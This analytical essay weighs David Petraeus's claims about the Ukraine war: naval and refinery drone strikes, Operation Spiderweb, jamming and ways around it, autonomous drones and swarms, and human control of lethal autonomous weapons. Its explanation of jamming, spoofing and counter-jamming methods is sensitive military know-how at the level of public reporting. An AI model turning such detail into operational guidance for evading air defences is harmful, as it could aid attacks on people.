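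Russia cannot easily replace its losses, because Turkey has closed the Bosporus to its warships. The closure has helped Ukraine a great deal, and it limits what other navies can learn from the campaign, since a country fighting in the Pacific could send more ships. But Petraeus is right about the main result, which is that Russia can no longer use its fleet to blockade Ukraine's ports. Jennifer Kavanagh, who criticized Petraeus in UnHerd, accepts that Ukraine resumed its grain trade because of the naval campaign.

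### Refineries and fuel

Ukraine's strikes on land targets reach much further. In 2024 Petraeus described drones flying into Russia to hit refineries, storage sites and other infrastructure "supporting the war effort". By 2025 he wanted Europe to help Ukraine put far more pressure on Russia's war economy. Refineries are good targets because they bring in export revenue and make fuel for the army, farms and everyone else, and because they are large, flammable and impossible to move.

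Long-range drones are slow, so they need gaps in Russia's air defences. Small Wars Journal's *How the United States is Learning from Drone Warfare in Ukraine* (2026) explains that Ukraine makes these gaps by first attacking radars and air defence systems in occupied territory. Drones such as the FP-1 then fly through to oil depots and airfields. According to the article, Ukraine aims both to cause economic damage and to deny Russia a safe rear area for its military equipment.

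Ukraine's drone strikes have severely reduced Russian oil refining. The Jerusalem Post's *Drone attacks nearly halve Russia's November oil refining, sources say*, a Reuters report, puts refining at about 400,000 tonnes a day in mid-November 2026, down from more than 700,000 at the end of October. Attacks had disrupted or stopped 15 of Russia's 35 major refineries. The timing is good evidence that the drones caused the drop. President Trump announced an energy ceasefire on 11 October. Neither side acknowledged agreeing to it, but Ukraine's strikes eased for about two weeks. Refining was high when that lull ended and fell by 45 per cent once the attacks resumed.

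However, the 45 per cent figure compares a good day with a bad one. Refineries started November at a high level, so the sources expected the month's average to be only 5 to 10 per cent below September and October. Ukraine kept attacking after that estimate. Charter'97's *Winter Storms Disrupted Russian Oil Shipments At Key Ports* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that refining had fallen to its lowest level since the late 1990s.

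Russia made 2.5 million tonnes of gasoline in November, about 600,000 less than it normally needs, according to Meduza's *Russia's gasoline output fell by a quarter in November* (2026). Imports of some 500,000 tonnes of fuel, mostly gasoline, should have covered most of the gap. Yet customer reports collected by an app showed the share of filling stations with gasoline falling from 90 to 49 per cent in less than three weeks. This was probably because the fuel was in the wrong places or because people were filling up while they could.

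Russia's export income has held up much better. Russia earned almost $21.2 billion from oil in October, about 65 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *Russia Oil Revenues Hit Five-Month High on Crude Rally, IEA Says* (2026). The war with Iran had pushed the price of Russian crude above $100 a barrel. Russia was also exporting slightly more crude than a year before, though about a third less refined fuel. When a drone strike shuts a refinery, Russia can sell the crude the refinery would have used. The strikes therefore cut fuel supplies more reliably than revenue, unless Ukraine also shuts the ports.

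Wickenden (2026) finds in *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* that Tuapse, once Russia's fourth-largest port for refined fuel, has loaded no refined fuel since August, after months of drone attacks. Fuel exports from Novorossiysk were about 80 per cent lower than in the previous October. Crude exports have been harder to stop. Seaborne shipments fell slightly in November, but Charter'97 attributes much of the disruption to storms.

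The government has gained less from high prices than the exporters have. It pays oil companies to sell fuel at home when they could earn more abroad, and these payments grow as world prices rise. The *Russia Chartbook* (2026) from KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, reports that the budget's oil and gas revenue fell by 14 per cent in the first ten months of 2026. Annual inflation was 6.9 per cent in October and economic growth had slowed to 1 per cent. The economy is weak, but it is far from being under the "crushing pressure" that Petraeus wants.

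### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used small, short-range drones to attack bomber bases thousands of kilometres apart. Its security service had hidden the drones in the roofs of trucks, which unwitting drivers took close to the airfields. The roofs then opened, and the drones flew the last few kilometres to the aircraft. Petraeus told MacAlpine that "a few million dollars' worth of drones" had taken out five to seven billion dollars' worth of strategic aircraft.

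The higher figure matches the estimate of Ukraine's security service, which said it had hit 41 aircraft and done $7 billion of damage. US officials told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. Independent analysts could identify roughly a dozen destroyed or damaged aircraft from satellite pictures and video. In the table, "a few million" is taken to mean $3 million, and every aircraft has the same value.

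| Count | Value of aircraft | Damage per dollar of drones |
|---|---|---|
| 41 hit, according to Ukraine | $5–7 billion | $1,700–2,300 |
| 20 hit, the upper US estimate | $2.4–3.4 billion | $800–1,100 |
| 10 destroyed, according to US officials | $1.2–1.7 billion | $400–570 |

Even the lowest ratio is extraordinary, but the dollar values are uncertain. Russia no longer builds the Tu-95 or the Tu-22M3, the main bombers it lost, so they have no current replacement price. An old bomber has a lower book value than a new one, but it may be worth more to an air force that cannot buy another. The cost figure of a few million dollars also leaves out the trucks, the agents and about 18 months of preparation. Most of that work would be hard to repeat now that Russia knows to search trucks.

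Petraeus concluded from Spiderweb and the fighting at the front that older weapons could no longer survive. A commentary in The Japan Times warned against drawing lessons from the attack only about expensive crewed weapons, since drones are just as dangerous to people, airports, hospitals and factories. Spiderweb is weak evidence that bombers are obsolete, because Russia had parked them in the open, and concrete shelters would have protected many of them from such small warheads.

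### The plan to make Russia stop

At the end of September 2025, Petraeus gave The Telegraph a plan for ending the war through harsher sanctions, money from Russia's frozen assets and many more drones. According to The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine's Drone Subs May Open Up a New Front*, he said that if all three happened at once, Russia might be "forced to halt the fighting because they can't achieve additional gains". Putin would stop because the front no longer moved and the losses from trying to move it kept rising. Petraeus didn't expect Ukraine to march on Moscow.

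UnHerd lists security guarantees in place of the frozen assets. Petraeus's views on guarantees are unclear. He told MacAlpine that a lasting peace needed "ironclad" guarantees, but told The Cipher Brief that they were "quite elusive" unless foreign troops stood in the front lines. Otherwise, he said, the West might as well give its weapons to Ukraine. He seems to mean arming Ukraine heavily and threatening further sanctions, more than promising to fight for it.

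His position on the frozen Russian assets also changed. In August 2025 he called for the West to seize $300 billion of Russian reserves, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Putin is obstacle to peace, retired US general Petraeus says*. By September he preferred using them as collateral for a loan, which Ukraine would repay only if Russia paid reparations. In December he said that the money could let Ukraine double its drone production, and that Russia's economy was "more fragile than I think many people realize", according to Telegrafi's *Former CIA director reveals 'two moves'*. That month the EU decided to borrow €90 billion to lend to Ukraine, and left the assets frozen.

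Kavanagh expected the plan to leave Ukraine "in an even worse position than it is now". She argued in UnHerd that long-range drones would bring only marginal benefits, because Russia was big enough to move important military assets and supply lines out of reach. In her view, the strikes would hurt Russia but would not stop it from supplying its troops or persuade Putin to make concessions. More drones would not solve Ukraine's shortage of soldiers either. She thought Ukraine's position was becoming dire and that negotiations were its best hope.

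She found the robotic submarines the strangest part because she thought sinking more ships would not affect the war on land. Ukraine's largest Toloka submarine has a claimed range of 1,000 nautical miles and a payload of about 11,000 pounds. The Maritime Executive suggests that its likely targets would include the Kerch Strait Bridge, which connects Russia to Crimea. Cutting the bridge would affect the land war, though Ukraine's repeated attacks on it have had limited success. In December 2025 Ukraine's security service said that an underwater drone had crippled a Russian submarine in Novorossiysk, which Russia denied.

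Kavanagh underestimated the long-range strikes. Russia cannot move refineries as it can bombers and ammunition depots, and by November 2026 Ukraine was attacking the country's largest refinery, at Omsk in Siberia. Drones have also started to threaten supplies nearer the front. Small Wars Journal describes a "logistics lockdown" in which mid-range drones attack trucks on the highways between Russia and Crimea. It also reports that in February 2026 Ukrainian forces won control of the air with small drones near Pokrovske, in the Dnipropetrovsk region, then counterattacked and pushed the Russians back. That success was local, but it is some evidence against her argument that drones mainly help the defender.

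She has been right about Putin so far. Russia and Ukraine agreed on a large prisoner exchange in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026, but made no progress on a ceasefire, territory or security guarantees, according to Xinhua's *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end* (2026). A week later, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Putin plans to continue war against Ukraine until at least spring 2027* relayed a New York Times report that Putin was not ready for serious talks. However, the negotiations she recommended have not stopped the war.

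Petraeus could fairly answer that nobody has tried his whole plan. Ukraine has more drones, but the assets stayed frozen. By Wickenden's figures, China and India spent more on Russian fossil fuels in October than in any month since at least January 2022. But his plan is hard to disprove because it needs several governments to do difficult things at once, and the difficulty of getting them to do so is a fault in the plan.

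In April 2026 Petraeus told CBS News that Russia "no longer has the upper hand". His main evidence was Ukraine's incremental gains of ground, but these covered only two months, a short period in a war this slow. The casualty figures are stronger evidence. Hauschild reported in September that about 45,000 Russians a month were being killed or seriously wounded, far more than Moscow could recruit. If that continues, Russia will have to conscript more men or attack less. Petraeus is probably right that Russia has lost its momentum, but Putin can keep fighting as long as he can find soldiers and sell oil at $100 a barrel.

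## Jamming, autonomous flight and swarms

Petraeus expects the war to change again once software replaces drone pilots, a shift driven mainly by jamming. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) judged electronic warfare the most effective way to stop drones. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan write that Ukrainian crews now launch drones expecting to lose their control links within minutes.

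### What a jammer attacks

An ordinary FPV drone needs two radio links. The control link carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and the video link carries the camera's picture back. Many drones also use satellite navigation signals such as GPS. A jammer drowns out one of these signals with a stronger one on the same frequency. A jammer mounted on a truck works best against the control link in the last seconds of an attack, when the drone is close to the truck, far from its pilot and often too low for a clear radio path.

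When the control link fails, the drone may cut its motors and fall, or keep flying without control, depending on its settings. When only the video fails, the pilot can still steer but can't see, and will probably miss anything that moves. Losing satellite navigation matters least to an FPV pilot, who steers by eye. It matters more to a reconnaissance drone that uses GPS to hold its position, and most to a long-range drone that must navigate for hours. False satellite signals can be worse than none, because they can lead a drone off course without any sign of a fault.

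CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls the link to the operator a "tether", which today's unmanned systems need in order to fly, navigate, identify targets and fire. A drone can operate without the tether only once software does all four jobs.

### Ways around the jamming

The cheapest response to jamming is to change frequency. A crew can move to a band that nearby jammers don't cover, or use a radio that hops between frequencies. Either works only until the enemy adapts. Petraeus and Flanagan write that a technique that works on Monday may be obsolete by Friday.

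Fibre-optic drones avoid radio jamming because a cable carries both commands and video, so the pilot keeps a clear picture all the way to the target. But CBS News notes that their range is limited and cable is in short supply. The drone also has to carry the spool, which leaves less weight for explosives or batteries, and a snagged cable can end the flight. Each drone still needs its own pilot, so fibre doesn't ease the pilot shortage.

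Onboard software can help with both problems. In the simplest version, the pilot marks a target on the screen and the software steers towards it, even if the radio fails in the last stretch. Trees, smoke or a sudden turn can make the software lose the target. Other software works out the drone's position by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, which is harder over snow or in fog. Advanced Navigation, the company Petraeus has backed, also works on navigation without GPS.

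### "Drones that you can't jam"

"What's coming is going to be algorithmically piloted drones that you can't jam," Petraeus told CBS News in April 2026. He argues that jamming cuts the link to the pilot, but software removes the need for that link. In his view, one person can then direct many drones, which makes swarms possible.

Jamming does disrupt remote control, but the problem is easy to overstate. Petraeus and Flanagan describe an assault near Kharkiv in December 2024 in which Ukraine's 13th National Guard brigade sent no soldiers forward. Remotely controlled ground vehicles laid and cleared mines and fired on Russian positions while drones scouted and bombed. Infantry later took the ground. Pilots in separate places controlled all the machines by watching shared video, and the brigade lost nothing to jamming. Careful planning can evidently keep remote control working for at least one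 operation.

Petraeus is right in the narrow sense that an enemy cannot jam the link to a pilot if software flies the drone without one. But the drone still depends on its sensors. Smoke can block a camera's view, and a decoy or good camouflage can fool the software that interprets the images. According to Petraeus and Flanagan, China's military has published doctrine on attacking an opponent's AI by corrupting data and disrupting algorithms. False signals can still mislead a drone that uses GPS. Soldiers can also shoot down a drone, catch it in a net or ram it with another drone, whether a person or software is flying it.

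The number of drones one person can direct depends on how much that person still has to do. A pilot now spends 30 to 60 minutes on a flight. If software did the flying and an operator needed one minute to check and approve each attack, that operator could handle 30 to 60 attacks in the same time, provided they did not all come at once. Most of the saving in pilots would come from automating the flying, so an army could keep human approval and still need far fewer pilots, as long as the communications link for approvals kept working.

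Petraeus also expects machines to do more of the carrying, loading and launching of drones. In an interview with RBC-Ukraine, reported in InternetUA's *Екс-директор ЦРУ* (2026), he predicted that box-like launchers would replace "a few guys in a pickup".

The last step is the weakest, because drones in a swarm have to share information, usually by radio. Removing the link to the pilot still leaves those links to jam, though they are harder to break when the drones fly close together, because the signals between them are strong. A drone that uses no radio at all is very hard to jam, but it is also hard to coordinate with others. If jamming did break a swarm's links, each drone could carry on alone, but five might hit the same truck while another truck drove away.

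### How autonomous are today's drones?

Discussions of autonomous drones often conflate several abilities. Software may guide a drone only on its final approach, after a pilot has picked the target. It may choose the target itself within an area people have set. In a fully autonomous system, as Petraeus uses the term, people define the mission and the machine carries it out. Swarming is a separate ability in which drones coordinate with one another, and a person may still approve every attack.

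| Ability | Reported example | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| None: remote control | The assault near Kharkiv, December 2024 | Pilots steered every machine |
| Guidance in the last stretch | Target correction on some drones, from Euromaidan Press | Adjusted the drone's aim |
| Finding a type of target | X-Drone's software, from *Ukranian Drones* | Found a stationary target, such as an oil tank, and hit it without a pilot |
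| Choice of target | Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia, from Hauschild | Flew to a set location and chose the exact target there |
| Full autonomy | Ten Ukrainian "Terminator" drones, tested in 2024, from Hauschild | Attacked Russian soldiers without human oversight |
| Small swarm | Swarmer's software, from Euromaidan Press | Worked out which drone would strike first |

The categories overlap, since the Russian drones were also fully autonomous if nobody was supervising them in flight. *Ukranian Drones*, a press report, adds that Conflict Armament Research investigators have found AI in downed Russian drones. The "Terminator" test is the most striking case, but Hauschild reports that the number of soldiers the drones targeted is unknown. The Ukrainian company Saker had earlier said that its Scout drone had carried out small-scale autonomous attacks, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Perilous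 Coming Age of AI Warfare*.

*Drone Swarms Go to War* calls autonomous swarms "a battlefield staple" in Ukraine, which is a large exaggeration. Euromaidan Press counts just over a hundred missions with Swarmer's software, each using three to eight drones. That is roughly 300 to 800 drones in total, compared with about 200,000 remotely controlled ones every month. Petraeus and Flanagan put the number of individual drones with AI-assisted targeting only "in the thousands".

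### When will full autonomy arrive?

In April 2026, Petraeus told CBS News that fully autonomous systems would be possible "within a couple of years", probably in Ukraine first. By his own definition they already existed, because the "Terminator" drones had flown in 2024. That test only became public in June 2026, two months after he spoke. It is still unclear when armies will use such weapons routinely.

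Petraeus has been less consistent about when autonomous systems will arrive. In his Lords lecture on 1 September he expected full autonomy "in the months and years ahead", according to UK Defence Journal. Two weeks later, InternetUA reported his view that autonomous systems would appear in much larger numbers before the end of 2026. In October he said "just four years from now, we will have autonomous systems", according to TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026). He probably meant something more ambitious that time, since he went on to describe networks of autonomous systems and AI "staff officers" that never sleep. He has never said how many drones would have to fly autonomously for his forecast to come true.

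Regular use within a couple of years looks plausible in Ukraine, where engineers work beside combat units and both armies have already tested the technology. The United States will probably take longer. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks autonomous drones among the hardest challenges in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Petraeus and Flanagan point out that the Pentagon's Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems by mid-2025 but delivered hundreds.

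Large swarms are further off. Hauschild quotes CSIS's 2025 judgement that swarming was at the stage of "small-scale experiments" and that nobody had yet developed drones that communicate, make decisions and adapt together. A Ukrainian defence source told Hauschild in September 2026 that large AI-enabled swarms were still not achievable. Oleksandr Kamyshin, the architect of Ukraine's drone programme, was more hopeful in CBS News' *Drone swarms* (2026), saying that neither country had fully mastered the technology but that both were getting close to using it. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* says that people often invoke swarming with little understanding of what is possible today.

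### Is there "no defence" against swarms?

Petraeus told Hauschild that there was "no defence" against swarms. A few days earlier, in the Lords, he had said "no adequate defense", which is easier to support. Lieutenant General Joseph Jarrard has said that US bases lack the sensors and counter-drone systems to deal with swarms, according to Modern Action's *US military bases lack defenses against drone swarms* (2026). But Petraeus is comparing today's defences with a weapon that does not yet exist on a large scale, and the defences will change too.

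He also told Hauschild that "currently, 90 per cent of drones can be taken down", but didn't say which drones he meant. The figure fits long-range drones attacking cities better than FPV drones, since one Ukrainian operator says his sector's FPV units succeed more than half the time. It is separate from the estimate that drones cause nearly 90 per cent of Russian casualties.

A defence that stops 90 per cent of drones still lets many through. Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones, the propeller-driven kind it sends against Ukrainian cities, in October 2025, according to CSIS. Such a defence would have let about 530 of them reach their targets. Of 1,000 drones launched together, 100 would get through, and more if the defender ran short of interceptors.

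Losing the ability to jam would also matter. Suppose that jamming now stops 600 of every 1,000 drones, and that guns and interceptors stop 300 of the remaining 400. This split is invented, but the total matches Petraeus's 90 per cent. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 drones if either part of the defence fell short.

| Situation | Stopped | Get through |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts work as now | 900 | 100 |
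| Jamming works, but guns and interceptors can engage only 200 drones | 750 | 250 |
| Jamming fails, and guns and interceptors can engage all 1,000 | 750 | 250 |
| Jamming fails, and guns and interceptors can engage only 400 | 300 | 700 |

In the worst case, seven times as many drones get through, even though they don't coordinate. Large numbers of drones that nobody can jam would be dangerous well before anyone built a true swarm. Price makes this harder for the defender. *A top NATO commander says cheap drones are breaking the West's old...* (Baker, 2026) quotes John Stringer, NATO's deputy supreme commander in Europe, as saying that the days of meeting every threat with fast jets and surface-to-air missiles "are over".

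American companies are working on weapons meant to stop many drones without using a separate interceptor for each. The New York Times' *As drone warfare evolves, the Pentagon sees its own vulnerabilities* describes high-powered microwaves meant to bring down large swarms. The microwaves would attack the drones' electronics, so a drone without a radio link would still be vulnerable.

Petraeus's own answer is to automate the defence. At a summit in New Delhi in October, he described AI agents that would combine information from air-defence sensors for commanders, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Sees AI Agents Combining Sensors for Air Defense* (2026). In the RBC-Ukraine interview, he imagined a person watching the whole air picture and telling the machine which threats to deal with. He also worries about terrorism, and told CBS News that delivery drones from companies such as Amazon and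 Walmart would fill civilian skies, which could make an attack harder to spot.

### Who approves the attack?

Writers on autonomous weapons often distinguish a human "in the loop", who approves each attack, from one "on the loop", who lets the machine act but can step in. Petraeus told Axios in December 2023 that humans would be "on the loop rather than in the loop" (*U.S. not ready for era of robotic, AI world wars*). He said a person would at some point tell the machine it was free to act according to its program.

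In 2025 MacAlpine asked Petraeus whether this frightened him. "Of course it does," he said, but he added that a CIA director learns to deal with the world as it is. He called it a "very legitimate" concern that a machine might use force with no human in the loop. The next year he and Flanagan wrote that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose".

They want to keep people in some decisions. In their scheme, a commander sets limits before the mission, including where the machines may go, how long they may operate, what they may attack and when they must abort. In their example, a commander lets machines strike armoured vehicles in a defined corridor but requires human confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. People would also decide when to escalate and whether a strike serves its political purpose.

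Their example shows how hard this would be under jamming, when autonomy is most useful. If the link is down, nobody can confirm a target near the hospital, so the drone has to hold its fire and the enemy can park there safely. Jamming also undermines supervision by a human on the loop, who can call off an attack only while the link works.

The case against waiting for human approval is strongest when the link is lost or when there are only seconds to react, as in defence against a large drone attack. It is much weaker for a strike on a refinery, or for the hunt for a single soldier that Petraeus watched in Ukraine, because a few seconds for approval add little to a flight of many minutes. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* would give AI more freedom to gather and sort intelligence but require immediate human approval to designate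 and engage a target.

CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) accepted that faster machines would have an advantage, but warned that giving up human control over war could be catastrophic. Petraeus and Flanagan acknowledge this risk, and describe how one side's autonomous weapons might set off the other's autonomous defences and within minutes draw both into a larger fight that no commander ordered. Limits set in advance might prevent this, but neither side would know the other's limits.

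Autonomous weapons also face legal objections. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to spare anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Hauschild reports that the targeting software can tell civilians from soldiers, but recognising a uniform is easier than recognising a surrender. Petraeus and Flanagan's example of tanks in a corridor is a much easier case than the men the "Terminator" drones attacked. If the software kills the wrong person, it may be unclear whether the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer is responsible. Many people object more simply that a machine should not decide who dies. Petraeus replies that commanders must remain accountable for the limits they set, even when they don't approve each strike.

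American policy leaves room for Petraeus's view. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which need not mean human approval of every shot, as the Modern War Institute at West Point explains. Lethal autonomous systems also need a senior official's permission, according to The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's Bet on Autonomous Warfare*, though critics fear that the speed of machine warfare will eliminate this safeguard. Admiral Brad Cooper, who holds Petraeus's former job as head of US Central Command, takes a stricter line. TechSpot quotes him as saying that humans will "always make final decisions on what to shoot".

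On 5 September 2026, 128 countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Britain, agreed on a non-binding text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. New Vision's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Stop Killer Robots campaign accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. More than 70 states had backed the draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But the talks work by consensus, so a few governments can block a proposal that the rest support.

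In November the same countries agreed to spend two years, until November 2028, working on an international instrument. They chose the word "elaborate" because some had objected to "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Three days later Spoljaric, the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026). If Petraeus's April forecast is right, fully autonomous weapons will be in use before the countries have finished.
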